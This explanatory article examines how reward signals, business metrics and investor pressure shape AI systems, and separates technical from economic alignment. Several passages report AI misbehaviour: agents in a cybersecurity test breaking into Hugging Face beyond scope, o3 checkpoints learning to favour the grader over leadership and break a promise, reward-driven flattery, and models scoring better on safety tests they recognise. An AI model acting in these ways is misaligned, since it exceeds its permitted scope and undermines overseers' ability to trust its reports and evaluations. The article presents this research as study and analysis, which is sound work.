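# The economic alignment problem: how market incentives and corporate metrics shape what AI systems are built to do

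## How firms set the objectives of AI systems

The economic alignment problem is the possibility that an AI system does what its maker rewards when the public would have wanted it rewarded for something else. Companies choose their AI systems' training objectives under pressure from customers, investors and rivals. A system can therefore work exactly as its maker intended and still serve people badly, as a well-built slot machine does. Economic alignment means that what earns a firm money is also good for the people its products affect.

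Most of the debate concerns large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (from Anthropic) and Gemini (from Google). These programs answer questions, write software and, as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Their behaviour comes from several stages of training and from the instructions they are given when they are used, rather than from rules written line by line. At every stage, somebody has to decide what counts as good.

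### How a language model gets its behaviour

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model in short pieces called tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The software is minimising the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. This formula has no term for customers or profit. The resulting model continues any text plausibly, but it may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

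Fine-tuning on examples makes the model usable. Employees, contractors and increasingly other models write sample requests and good replies to them, and the developer trains the model to predict those replies. The writers follow the developer's guidelines on how long and how warm replies should be and which requests to refuse.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies of its own and each reply receives a score, the reward signal. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For some tasks a program can compute the score, for instance by running the code that the model wrote and counting how many tests it passes. No program can check a letter of condolence that way, so developers ask people. Raters see two replies, A and B, and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a number r that fits the raters' choices, usually on the assumption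 that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Under this formula, a reply that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons with it. The reward model can score millions of replies that no person reads, and firms use those scores to train the main model.

Developers often combine several scores, for example

R = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × safety + w₃ × user ratings

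and somebody has to set the weights. The larger w₃ is, the more correctness the model will give up for the same gain in ratings. User ratings can enter training directly in this way, as thumbs-up and thumbs-down data did in OpenAI's April 2025 update of its GPT-4o model.

The last stage is deployment. The operator, the business or person who builds a product on the model, writes a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives before every conversation. An airline might instruct its assistant to discuss only the airline's own flights. When OpenAI runs ChatGPT or Anthropic runs the Claude app, the developer is also the operator.

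| Stage | Who decides | What they decide | Business measures that can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The developer's research leads | Which texts to use and how much computing to spend | Expected sales, for example more code in the data if the firm sells coding tools |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Authors of the guidelines, and the people who write replies | What a good reply looks like | Customer requests, benchmark scores |
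| Reinforcement learning | Researchers who design the reward | Which signals to use and how to weigh them | User ratings, engagement, benchmark scores |
| Choice of a version to release | Product managers and executives | Which candidate reaches the public | A/B tests, revenue, leaderboard rank |
| Deployment | The operator | The instructions | Sales, cost per conversation |

Choosing which version to release involves no training, but it can matter a good deal. A developer usually has several candidates, which differ in their training or their instructions. In an A/B test, it gives two groups of users different versions and compares a metric such as revenue or engagement (how often and how long people use the product). It also runs the candidates on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions that outsiders use to rank competing models. If a team trains five candidates and releases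 the one that people use longest, it has selected for long use, even if engagement was never part of a reward signal.

People also make fewer of these decisions without AI help than the table suggests. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. The company warned that misbehaving models could introduce flaws into the training of later ones.

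### Two routes from a commercial goal to behaviour

A commercial goal can shape a model's behaviour through training or through instructions. Suppose a shopping assistant keeps recommending the expensive headphones. Perhaps the developer's reward signal counted completed purchases, and the model learned to do this because it raised the score. Or perhaps the shop wrote "recommend higher-margin products first" in the system prompt. A customer would see the same recommendation in either case.

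A habit that a model learned in training is harder to find and remove than an instruction in its prompt. The habit is stored in the model's parameters, so it is present in every product that uses the model. No one can read it there as text, and removing it takes further training. It may be one that nobody at the company wanted or knew about. An operator writes an instruction deliberately for one deployment and can delete it in a minute, and anyone with access to the prompt can read it.

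The effects of instructions are also easier to study than those of reward signals. Researchers can test an instruction by changing the prompt while holding the model fixed. To show that a reward signal caused a behavior, they need the developer's training records or must train comparable models with and without that signal, which few people outside the companies can afford to do at full scale.

A model's training also determines how far it obeys its operator's instructions. If an operator tells a model to hide a cheaper product from a customer, the model may comply or refuse, depending on what its developer rewarded during training.

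### Proxies, externalities and market discipline

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. A call centre that wants good service may count calls per hour, because calls are easy to count. Thumbs-up ratings, minutes of use and benchmark scores are also proxies. Researchers have worked out formal conditions under which optimising a proxy heavily leads to worse results on the goal it stands for.

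An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so does not enter the firm's profit. When a bar sells drinks until three in the morning, for example, its neighbours lose sleep. When a criminal uses a chatbot to write a fraud, the victim is usually not the chatbot company's customer. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) similarly complained that the document offering Anthropic's shares to the public dealt at length with dangers to shareholders and only slightly with dangers to everyone else. Anthropic did warn there of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported. It added that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which would leave much of the loss with the people who suffered it.

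Market discipline is the pressure a firm faces to behave safely when unsafe behavior loses it customers, revenue or reputation. For example, a restaurant that gives its diners food poisoning soon loses customers.

### How the developers earn and spend money

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, sell access to them in several ways. Consumers pay a monthly subscription for a chat application, enterprises buy access for their staff, and software companies pay, usually per token, for an API that lets their own programs send requests to the model. OpenAI has also begun to sell advertising, and MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (2026) predicted that a stock-market listing would press the company to earn more from it. Subscription revenue depends on renewals, API revenue on volume of use, and advertising revenue on users'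 attention.

OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users and earns about half its revenue from consumers and half from businesses, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Its business sales doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, which implies that they supplied roughly three quarters of the company's growth. Anthropic depends more on business customers. The investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) put enterprise sales at 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June, before the company published its share-offering document.

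Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It had been $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, took these figures from the company's filing with the US securities regulator. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million, which Anthropic blamed mainly on computing power bought under expensive short-term contracts. Excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges, it made an operating profit of 15% of revenue. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on notes that had risen in value.

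OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). On that measure, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) put its 2025 spending at $34 billion and its revenue at $13 billion. OpenAI has not published these accounts, so the figures come from documents that reporters saw and from people who spoke to them privately. The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes all the sales that its cloud partners make, whereas OpenAI includes only its own share of some partner sales, so the gap between $17 billion and $10 billion is probably smaller than it looks.

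Investors fund the costs that revenue from customers does not cover. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, the largest ever (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing, citing safety (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026), and is now expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Meanwhile, it is seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but it lowered both targets after interest fell short.

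Shareholders do not automatically set a company's objectives. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit that it has named for itself. The law does not specify how much weight each should get. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines the public benefit as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters.

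### Why spending commitments create pressure

Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That $70 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the current rate, since four quarters like the last one would bring in about $68 billion. The company can pay it. Nolan reported that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the share sale, and some of the new capacity will replace the costly short-term computing that Anthropic now rents. Future customers or investors will have to provide the remaining $825 billion or so.

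A developer in this position owes the money whether or not customers come. It also cannot count on selling the same model at the same price for long. Price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Customers can switch to a rival or to an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, and which can be cheaper. To fill its data centres at prices that cover their cost, the developer needs a model that customers prefer to the alternatives, and a new one each time the alternatives improve.

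The third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of how quickly revenue responds to changes in an AI company's products. OpenAI's growth recovered as demand for its newer models and enterprise products picked up, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The company had also cut prices aggressively, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so the quality of its models cannot fully explain the recovery. Anthropic's growth slowed over the same months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown partly to a period when the practical quality of Anthropic's models was poor relative to competitors'.

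Share prices add to the pressure, since investors have paid for growth that has not happened yet. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) wrote that developers must offer steadily better models to justify their valuations, and cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Anthropic plans to keep up by using its models to speed up the research that produces the next ones. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

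## Technical alignment and economic alignment

Technical alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the objective that its developer or operator intends. Economic alignment means that the market rewards firms for building what is good for the people affected. Because training is imprecise, a company with the best motives can still fail at technical alignment. Flawless engineering would not guarantee economic alignment, since a developer with full control over a model's behaviour would still have to choose that behaviour, and its spending commitments would influence the choice.

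### What "alignment" has meant

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who use a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they "really desire" (Gabriel, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, 2020). *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, when researchers used it for the problem of keeping very capable future systems from acting against human interests. Other academics and the AI companies then applied it to problems of their own.

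Jha and colleagues find three meanings of "alignment" in use today. Some authors call a system aligned if it reliably does the task its developers intend. Others call it misaligned if its use causes or worsens harmful social trends. The third meaning comes from the original concern about AI takeover, and it counts a system as misaligned if it steers the world towards outcomes people do not want. A recommender system that maximises clicks may do its task perfectly while spreading falsehoods, so some authors call it misaligned and others do not. Technical alignment covers both reliability and takeover, since an unreliable assistant and a system that resists control both fail to do what their developers intend. The recommender's falsehoods are a problem of economic alignment if its designers chose to maximise clicks because clicks earn money.

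Besides intentions, Gabriel lists instructions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values as possible targets for alignment. Literal obedience to instructions is a poor target, as King Midas discovered when everything he touched turned to gold. Intentions also have a weakness, which Großmann (2026) describes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and after an accident people can describe almost any harm as unintended, so "misaligned" comes to mean only "turned out badly". Großmann would fix the target in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known at the time. By that standard, if an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, harm from language models decades later would not show that the system had been misaligned.

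### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, approach the subject through welfare economics, which studies how to rank outcomes for a whole society. They call a system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator (whoever creates, runs and controls it), regardless of its effects on others. They call it socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

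An operator seeking direct alignment has to work out what it wants, convey that to the system, and get the system to act on it. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves race out of the data because he wants no racial bias. The program still makes biased choices because it infers race from names, addresses and schools, so Ted has a direct alignment problem. Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and leaves it running. His system does what he wants, so the failure is one of social alignment.

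The paper later retells Mark's story, but this time he is dismayed by the polarisation. Now he has a direct alignment problem, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The program and its effect on voters are the same in both versions. So nobody can tell from the system alone whether it is technically aligned, because that also depends on what its maker wanted.

The gap between direct and social alignment consists of externalities. Korinek and Balwit say an AI system creates an externality when it affects people without their agreement and without compensating them. Their examples include surveillance, unfair discrimination in lending, and lower wages for workers whom AI displaces. They also include the harm to a customer whom a system manipulates into buying something on false pretences, although the usual definition of an externality would exclude this harm because the customer is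 a party to the transaction.

Social alignment does not require a system to cause no harm at all. Suppose a company can release one of three versions of a video app. Version A earns $5 million and does $3 million of harm to other people. Version B earns $4 million and does $1 million of harm. Version C earns $1 million and harms nobody. If society simply adds up gains and losses, it ranks each version *a* by

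W(a) = profit(a) − harm(a)

which gives $2 million for A, $3 million for B and $1 million for C. A company that cares only about profit picks A, while society would pick B. A tax equal to the harm would leave the company with exactly society's figures, and it would pick B too. Economists call this internalising the externality.

Externalities can also be beneficial. A tool that speeds up scientific discovery may be worth far more to the public than its maker can charge for it, as Korinek and Balwit note. Economic misalignment therefore includes the failure to build beneficial systems because they would be unprofitable. Most of the literature, however, concerns profitable systems that cause harm.

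Adding up gains and losses is only one way to judge what is good for society. Another common rule ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no general method can turn everyone's rankings into a complete and consistent ranking for society, unless one person dictates it. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a weaker standard, under which a system is socially aligned if its choices fit the rankings on which people broadly agree, such as that saving lives is good. Where people don't broadly agree, this standard doesn't determine whether a system is aligned. They also accept that a firm may harm its competitors by winning their customers, because society has decided to allow that.

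The same limit applies to economic alignment, which depends on what is "good for the people affected". Few people would dispute that a firm does harm if it profits from helping fraudsters, but it is less clear whether a firm does harm if it profits from flattering adults who enjoy it.

Social alignment is a property of an AI system, whereas economic alignment is a property of the incentives facing the firm that builds it. One can exist without the other. Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, imagine an assistant with privacy protections so strong that its developer cannot collect the data its business needs, which they call "value-aligned but not commercially viable". A rich altruist could still run such a system at a loss for years. A system can also harm society because its operator was careless or malicious, even when there is no money to be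 made from the harm.

### Different claims under similar names

The phrase "economic alignment problem" is also the title of a paper from February 2026 that makes a much larger claim. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that an economy organised around endless growth is itself out of line with human wellbeing and environmental sustainability, and that AI systems developed within it are unlikely to do better. They describe five facets of the problem:

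- **Growth in capabilities.** The computing power used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, and people tend to underestimate exponential change.
- **Unconstrained development.** "Effective accelerationism", a movement popular in Silicon Valley, holds that technology should advance as fast as possible with markets as its guide.
- **Economic growth and the environment.** If AI makes production more efficient, firms may produce so much more that total resource use rises. This is known as the rebound effect.
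- **Inequality and employment.** AI could replace workers and concentrate income among its owners, and widen the gap between rich and poor countries.
- **Meaning, identity and purpose.** Estimates from 2013 suggested that automation mainly threatened unsatisfying jobs. In the authors' analysis of 417 occupations, that pattern weakens or even reverses with estimates from 2023, which take language models into account.

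Their remedies come from post-growth economics, a school that rejects rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim by O'Neill and colleagues that developers in a growth-based economy would be training AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal. A reward signal made of code tests and user ratings has no term for economic growth. The economy can influence which products a firm builds and how many it sells, but it does not follow that a model will adopt growth as its own objective, and the paper reports no experiment in which one does. The facets on jobs and resource use do not depend on this step, since even a perfectly obedient system could cause both kinds of damage.

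O'Reilly, Strauss and colleagues (2024) make a narrower claim in *To Better Forecast AI, We Need to Learn Where Its Money Is Pointing*. They are concerned with the gap between how a company profits from its AI model and how society would want the company to make money from it. They accept that nobody can reliably predict where a technology will go, but they think this risk is knowable in advance because companies under pressure to keep profits growing behave in familiar ways.

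Their main evidence comes from research on Amazon's online shop. The most-clicked sponsored products were on average 17% more expensive than the alternatives and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. Amazon had sold advertisers the places at the top of the page, where the best results used to be, and shoppers kept clicking there. Amazon replied that the research misrepresents and overstates limited data, that it labels its advertisements clearly, and that many of its advertising services do not appear in the store at all. Even if the figures are right, they concern a dominant shop with an established advertising business. They show how a company can turn an algorithm that once served customers into one that serves its own margins, but not how soon a chatbot company with strong rivals would make the same change.

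Either of these claims could be true without the other. If every AI firm charged a fair price and never misled a customer, O'Reilly and colleagues would have little left to object to, but O'Neill and colleagues would still object to the energy and materials that a growing industry consumes. Economic alignment, as defined at the start of this section, is closer to O'Reilly and colleagues' narrower claim. It is somewhat broader because it also covers a firm that cuts its safety tests short to beat a rival, however it charges for the model.

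Several related terms add to the confusion. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) uses its title to describe the tendency of AI systems to suppress inconvenient information when given ordinary business goals, such as maximising profitability. The term therefore concerns how a model behaves under an instruction. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes aligning institutions together with the AI systems they deploy. "Reverse alignment", the title of a 2026 RadicalxChange event, refers to preparing economies and democracies for AI.

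A technical failure can also have an economic side. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann reports that one agent noted the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued, which makes this a case of technical misalignment. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) cites the same attack as an externality because one firm's agents imposed costs on another.

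### The four combinations

A product can be technically aligned or not, and economically aligned or not. The examples below are invented.

| | Economically aligned | Economically misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Technically aligned** | A tax assistant files correct returns. Its maker earns a fee only when a return needs no correction. | A companion app keeps lonely users online, exactly as its maker wished. Its maker earns advertising revenue by the minute. |
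| **Technically misaligned** | A tutoring program gives away the answers. Its maker loses fees when pupils fail their exams. | A news assistant invents scandals, against its maker's wishes. The scandals attract readers and advertising revenue. |

Economic alignment is usually a matter of degree, and it is imperfect even in the favorable case of the tax assistant. The maker loses its fee whenever a return needs correcting, so it has some reason to train the assistant to leave out legitimate deductions that an inspector might question, which would make customers overpay.

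The companion app's maker rewarded long sessions in training, and the model learned to ask a new question whenever a user said goodnight. An engineer who checks the app against its specification will find nothing wrong, but some users sleep less and stop calling their friends. Better training methods would not help these users and might make the app even harder to leave. Long sessions alone do not prove harm, however, because someone with nobody else to talk to may be better off with the app. Showing economic misalignment therefore requires evidence about users' lives.

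Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, proposes a test that does not need such evidence. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who exercises judgment over another person's important interests and owes that person loyalty. Lange argues that the developer of an assistant becomes a fiduciary when it designs the assistant to invite users' long-term reliance. If engagement metrics then shape how it trains the assistant, the developer has a conflict of loyalty, even if no user is harmed. This test would make it easier to hold the app's maker responsible, but it is a claim about what developers owe their users, and courts may not accept it.

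Engineers at the tutoring company rewarded the model for the number of exercises that pupils finished. The model learned to supply the answers, so pupils finished their exercises but failed their exams. The market helped to correct this technical mistake, because schools pay the company only when pupils pass. Its revenue fell, so it looked for the fault.

The news company also made a technical mistake. Its editors wanted true stories, but the training reward was reading time, and invented scandals keep people reading longer. This time revenue went up. An employee who suspects the problem has to persuade managers to spend money on an investigation that may reduce their income. A fault like this is likely to last longer than the tutoring program's, even if both are equally easy to fix.

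### Hard cases

A developer may publish rules that its own training undermines. Suppose the rules forbid flattery, but the reward signal includes user ratings, and users rate flattery highly. The trained model then flatters people, which makes it technically misaligned by the rules but a success by the reward. Under Großmann's requirement to fix the target in advance, the rules are the better standard, because the developer wrote them before training and outsiders can read them. But Korinek and Balwit point out that an observer can also infer goals from actions. A developer that discovers the flattery and retrains the model is like the dismayed Mark. One that sees the flattery, looks at its ratings and changes nothing is like the Mark who left his recommender running, and its written rules no longer describe what it intends.

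A company may sincerely want a safe model but be unable to tell whether it has one. Großmann collects mathematical results showing that no general procedure can certify the behaviour of a sufficiently complex system in every situation. These worst-case results do not rule out useful checks on particular systems, but practical tests have problems too. In one study he cites, models trained on texts describing safety evaluations refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that a model's familiarity with testing can inflate its score.

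A developer that cannot measure the safety of its system has an economic problem as well as a technical one. Its customers cannot measure safety either, and they will not pay extra for a quality they cannot detect, so a careful developer bears the cost of its care and earns no more than a careless one. Better measurement would help with both problems. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, doubts that measurement can improve very much, because a score for alignment with a complex goal would require a formal statement of that goal, which developers lack. This is a good argument against a single alignment score, but it is less persuasive against narrower measures, such as how often a model lies about whether it has finished a task.

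Next, consider a restaurant owner who asks an assistant for fifty fake reviews of a rival. If the assistant writes them, it serves its user at a stranger's expense. Korinek and Balwit's single "operator" is too simple for this case, because the user, the business offering the assistant and the developer may all want different things. Gabriel and Keeling distinguish four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They count an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours

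- the assistant over the user or society,
- the user over society,
- the developer over the user or society, or
- society over the user, for example by restricting people too much in the name of national security.

They add failures that harm users or society and benefit nobody, such as a simple breakdown.

Suppose a restaurant owner asks an AI assistant to write fifty fake reviews that would hurt a rival restaurant. If the developer trained the assistant to refuse such requests and it refuses, the assistant is technically aligned, even though it doesn't do what the owner wants. The developer may still have a financial incentive to allow these requests. If it charges by the token, it earns money from every review, while the rival has no say in the sale. If developers that refuse lose customers to developers that comply, the market rewards developers for assisting with the harm.

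A state laboratory has no customers or shareholders to please, so it cannot be economically misaligned in the strict sense, but rivalry, secrecy and error can still lead it to build harmful systems. Gabriel and Keeling count states among developers and point out that states have national goals. Korinek and Balwit warn that a system that suits one country may not suit the world, particularly when countries are competing for military advantage. Public ownership also does not prevent technical failure. The Dutch tax authority was not seeking profit when it used an algorithm to help choose which families to investigate for childcare benefit fraud, and it wrongly accused thousands of parents. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives this as an example of a system whose apparent goal departed from the intended one.

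### Can the two problems be separated?

Critics argue that the distinction does not hold in practice, because choosing a reward signal, including how heavily to weigh user ratings, is both an engineering decision and a business decision. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that much alignment research amounts to building a product that people will pay for. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a similar criticism, that alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise".

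Gabriel had already questioned what he calls the "simple thesis", the idea that engineers can first solve alignment and then load whatever values society chooses. He doubts this because training methods may suit some values better than others. Reinforcement learning maximises a total score, which fits the goal of producing as much happiness as possible. It fits less well with rights, which forbid certain acts however high the score. By picking a training method, a firm may therefore narrow the choice of values before anyone has discussed them.

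LaCroix offers the most developed account of how these problems mix. It starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) and cannot be sure of getting what it wanted. With an AI system as the agent, things can go wrong along three axes:

- **Objectives:** the goal in the system's training is a poor stand-in for the real one.
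- **Information:** people cannot see or check what the system is doing.
- **Principals:** the system serves some people's goals at the expense of others'.

Predictive policing, in which software tells police where to patrol, involves all three axes. The software learns from past arrests, which reflect where police have patrolled as much as where crime occurs. It sends patrols back to the same districts, where they make more arrests that seem to confirm its predictions. The residents have the most to lose and the least power to inspect or correct the system. LaCroix concludes that an analyst can separate the axes, but they affect one another in real deployments. LaCroix also criticises the common division of alignment into a technical part (how to encode values) and a normative part (which values to encode), because both parts concern objectives and neither deals with secrecy or power.

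That criticism is a weaker objection to the distinction between technical and economic alignment. Economic misalignment is largely a conflict between principals, in which the people who pay for a system and profit from it have more say than the people it affects. Technical misalignment is mostly a problem of objectives and information. The division is not exact, since a company may keep its test results secret for commercial reasons, which turns an incentive problem into an information problem.

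The best reason to distinguish the two is that they need different remedies. For direct alignment, Korinek and Balwit look to more robust ways of specifying and implementing goals. For social alignment, they look to norms, laws and taxes, because the system already does what its operator wants. Of the invented companies' products, a flawless training method would fix the tutoring program but would not help the companion app's users. A rule against advertising in companion apps might help those users, but it would not stop the tutor from giving away answers.

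LaCroix similarly assigns different institutions to different axes. Safety boards, regulators and liability law influence which objectives developers pursue. Audits and incident reports spread information, and public consultation gives more people a say. Progress on one axis can make progress on another harder. For example, consulting more groups makes it harder to write a single objective that satisfies them all.

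Some remedies help with both the economic and the technical problem. If the news company had to compensate the people its assistant defamed, invented scandals would stop being profitable and the company would have a reason to retrain the model. Its engineers would still have to find a training reward that favours true stories over gripping ones.

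## The argument that AI systems become what firms reward

The news company that profits from invented scandals is fictional, but some writers expect real AI companies to go the same way. AI systems "are created, owned, and managed by corporations, and will inherit their objectives", as the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly wrote in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023). The reasoning behind that sentence has four premises:

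1. Training moves an AI system towards whatever its developer rewards.
2. Firms choose what to reward by measures that track commercial success.
3. Competition removes the firms that choose otherwise, or makes them change.
4. Commercial success departs from the public interest in ways that matter.

If all four premises hold, AI systems will also depart from the public interest, even if nobody acts maliciously and no machine disobeys. Each premise is true to some extent, and how much of the conclusion holds depends on how far each one is true.

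### Do developers get what they reward?

Developers get the behaviour they reward, along with habits they did not intend. OpenAI offered ChatGPT users a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy", and rewarded its models in training for adopting that personality well. The reward also happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, replies that mentioned these creatures tended to score higher than replies to the same problem that did not.

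Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The other third appeared in replies where no one had rewarded them. As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy prompt as in replies with it. OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins in the example replies it was using to fine-tune GPT-5.5. That model's training had begun before staff traced the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool to prevent the mentions.

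A system can also earn the same reward by learning different lessons. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing program that developers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues more generally that training strengthens any internal pattern that leads to high-scoring behaviour, whatever else that pattern might lead to.

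The shopping assistant whose developer rewarded completed purchases might have learned to seek purchases, or to seek a high score by any means. It might follow a set of habits, such as mentioning free delivery. Or it might have some unrelated long-term aim and sell headphones only so that its developer leaves it unchanged. All of these assistants could score equally well in training and behave differently afterwards. The essay adds that training rarely pushes a model to the highest possible score. Many current models probably never try the cheats that would have been rewarded, so they never learn them, and their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining.

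Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, tested whether a model had learned to pursue the score itself. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at several points during reinforcement learning, without safety training. They made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on invented articles and textbooks. Copy A's texts stated that the grader, the process that scores replies, prefers one coding style while OpenAI's leadership prefers another. Copy B's texts stated the reverse. The researchers then asked both copies for code and calculated

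grader gap = (share of A's code in the first style) − (share of B's code in the first style)

The gap would be 1 for a model that always followed the grader, −1 for one that always followed the leadership, and near 0 for one that ignored both. The gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. In another test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by using it. What the model had read about the grader affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

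A model like this does what its developer rewards as long as it expects to be graded. Its behaviour towards a customer, when nobody is grading, is harder to predict. The experiment did not test the released o3, whose safety training may have changed this tendency.

Firms can correct unintended habits like these, but they tend to correct the ones they hear about. Users had complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, employees kept noticing goblins in its responses, and mentioning goblins brought OpenAI no revenue. If the reward had taught the model a habit that users enjoyed and that kept them subscribed, fewer people would have complained and the company would have had less reason to investigate. Unintended habits may vary widely at first, but the ones that survive should tend to be those that help sell the product.

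### Do firms reward what sells?

The Nerdy reward existed because OpenAI was offering its customers a feature. But developers also publish rules for their models' behaviour, have missions beyond profit, and employ people who care about both. The Gradient's essay, though critical of the industry, credits Anthropic with publishing Claude's principles and doubts that most of OpenAI's staff are there only to get rich. But it argues that an organisation's objectives differ from those of its members, and that revenue will always be at least one objective behind a company's decisions.

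The essay argues more convincingly that moral and commercial goals overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic both trained their models to be helpful, harmless and honest, which are moral ideals and also what people want from a product. Asking raters which of two replies they prefer resembles running a focus group. When both goals favor the same reply, nobody can tell from the model which one its developer was following. Cases where following a principle would lose the developer money are more informative. Refusing to flatter users would be a better test than refusing to explain how to make nerve gas, because few paying customers want nerve gas instructions.

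A company's research also gives some indication of its priorities. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared what five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities chose to study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly language models, from January 2020 to March 2025. A keyword search picked out papers that might concern safety or reliability, and an OpenAI model narrowed these to 1,178 by checking titles and abstracts. The model then assigned each paper to one of eight categories. Each institution received credit for its share of a paper's authors.

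Company research was concentrated in alignment and testing, which mostly deal with models before release. Universities produced most of the research on ethics and bias. In a separate keyword search, papers on high-risk uses and behaviours made up 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
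|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

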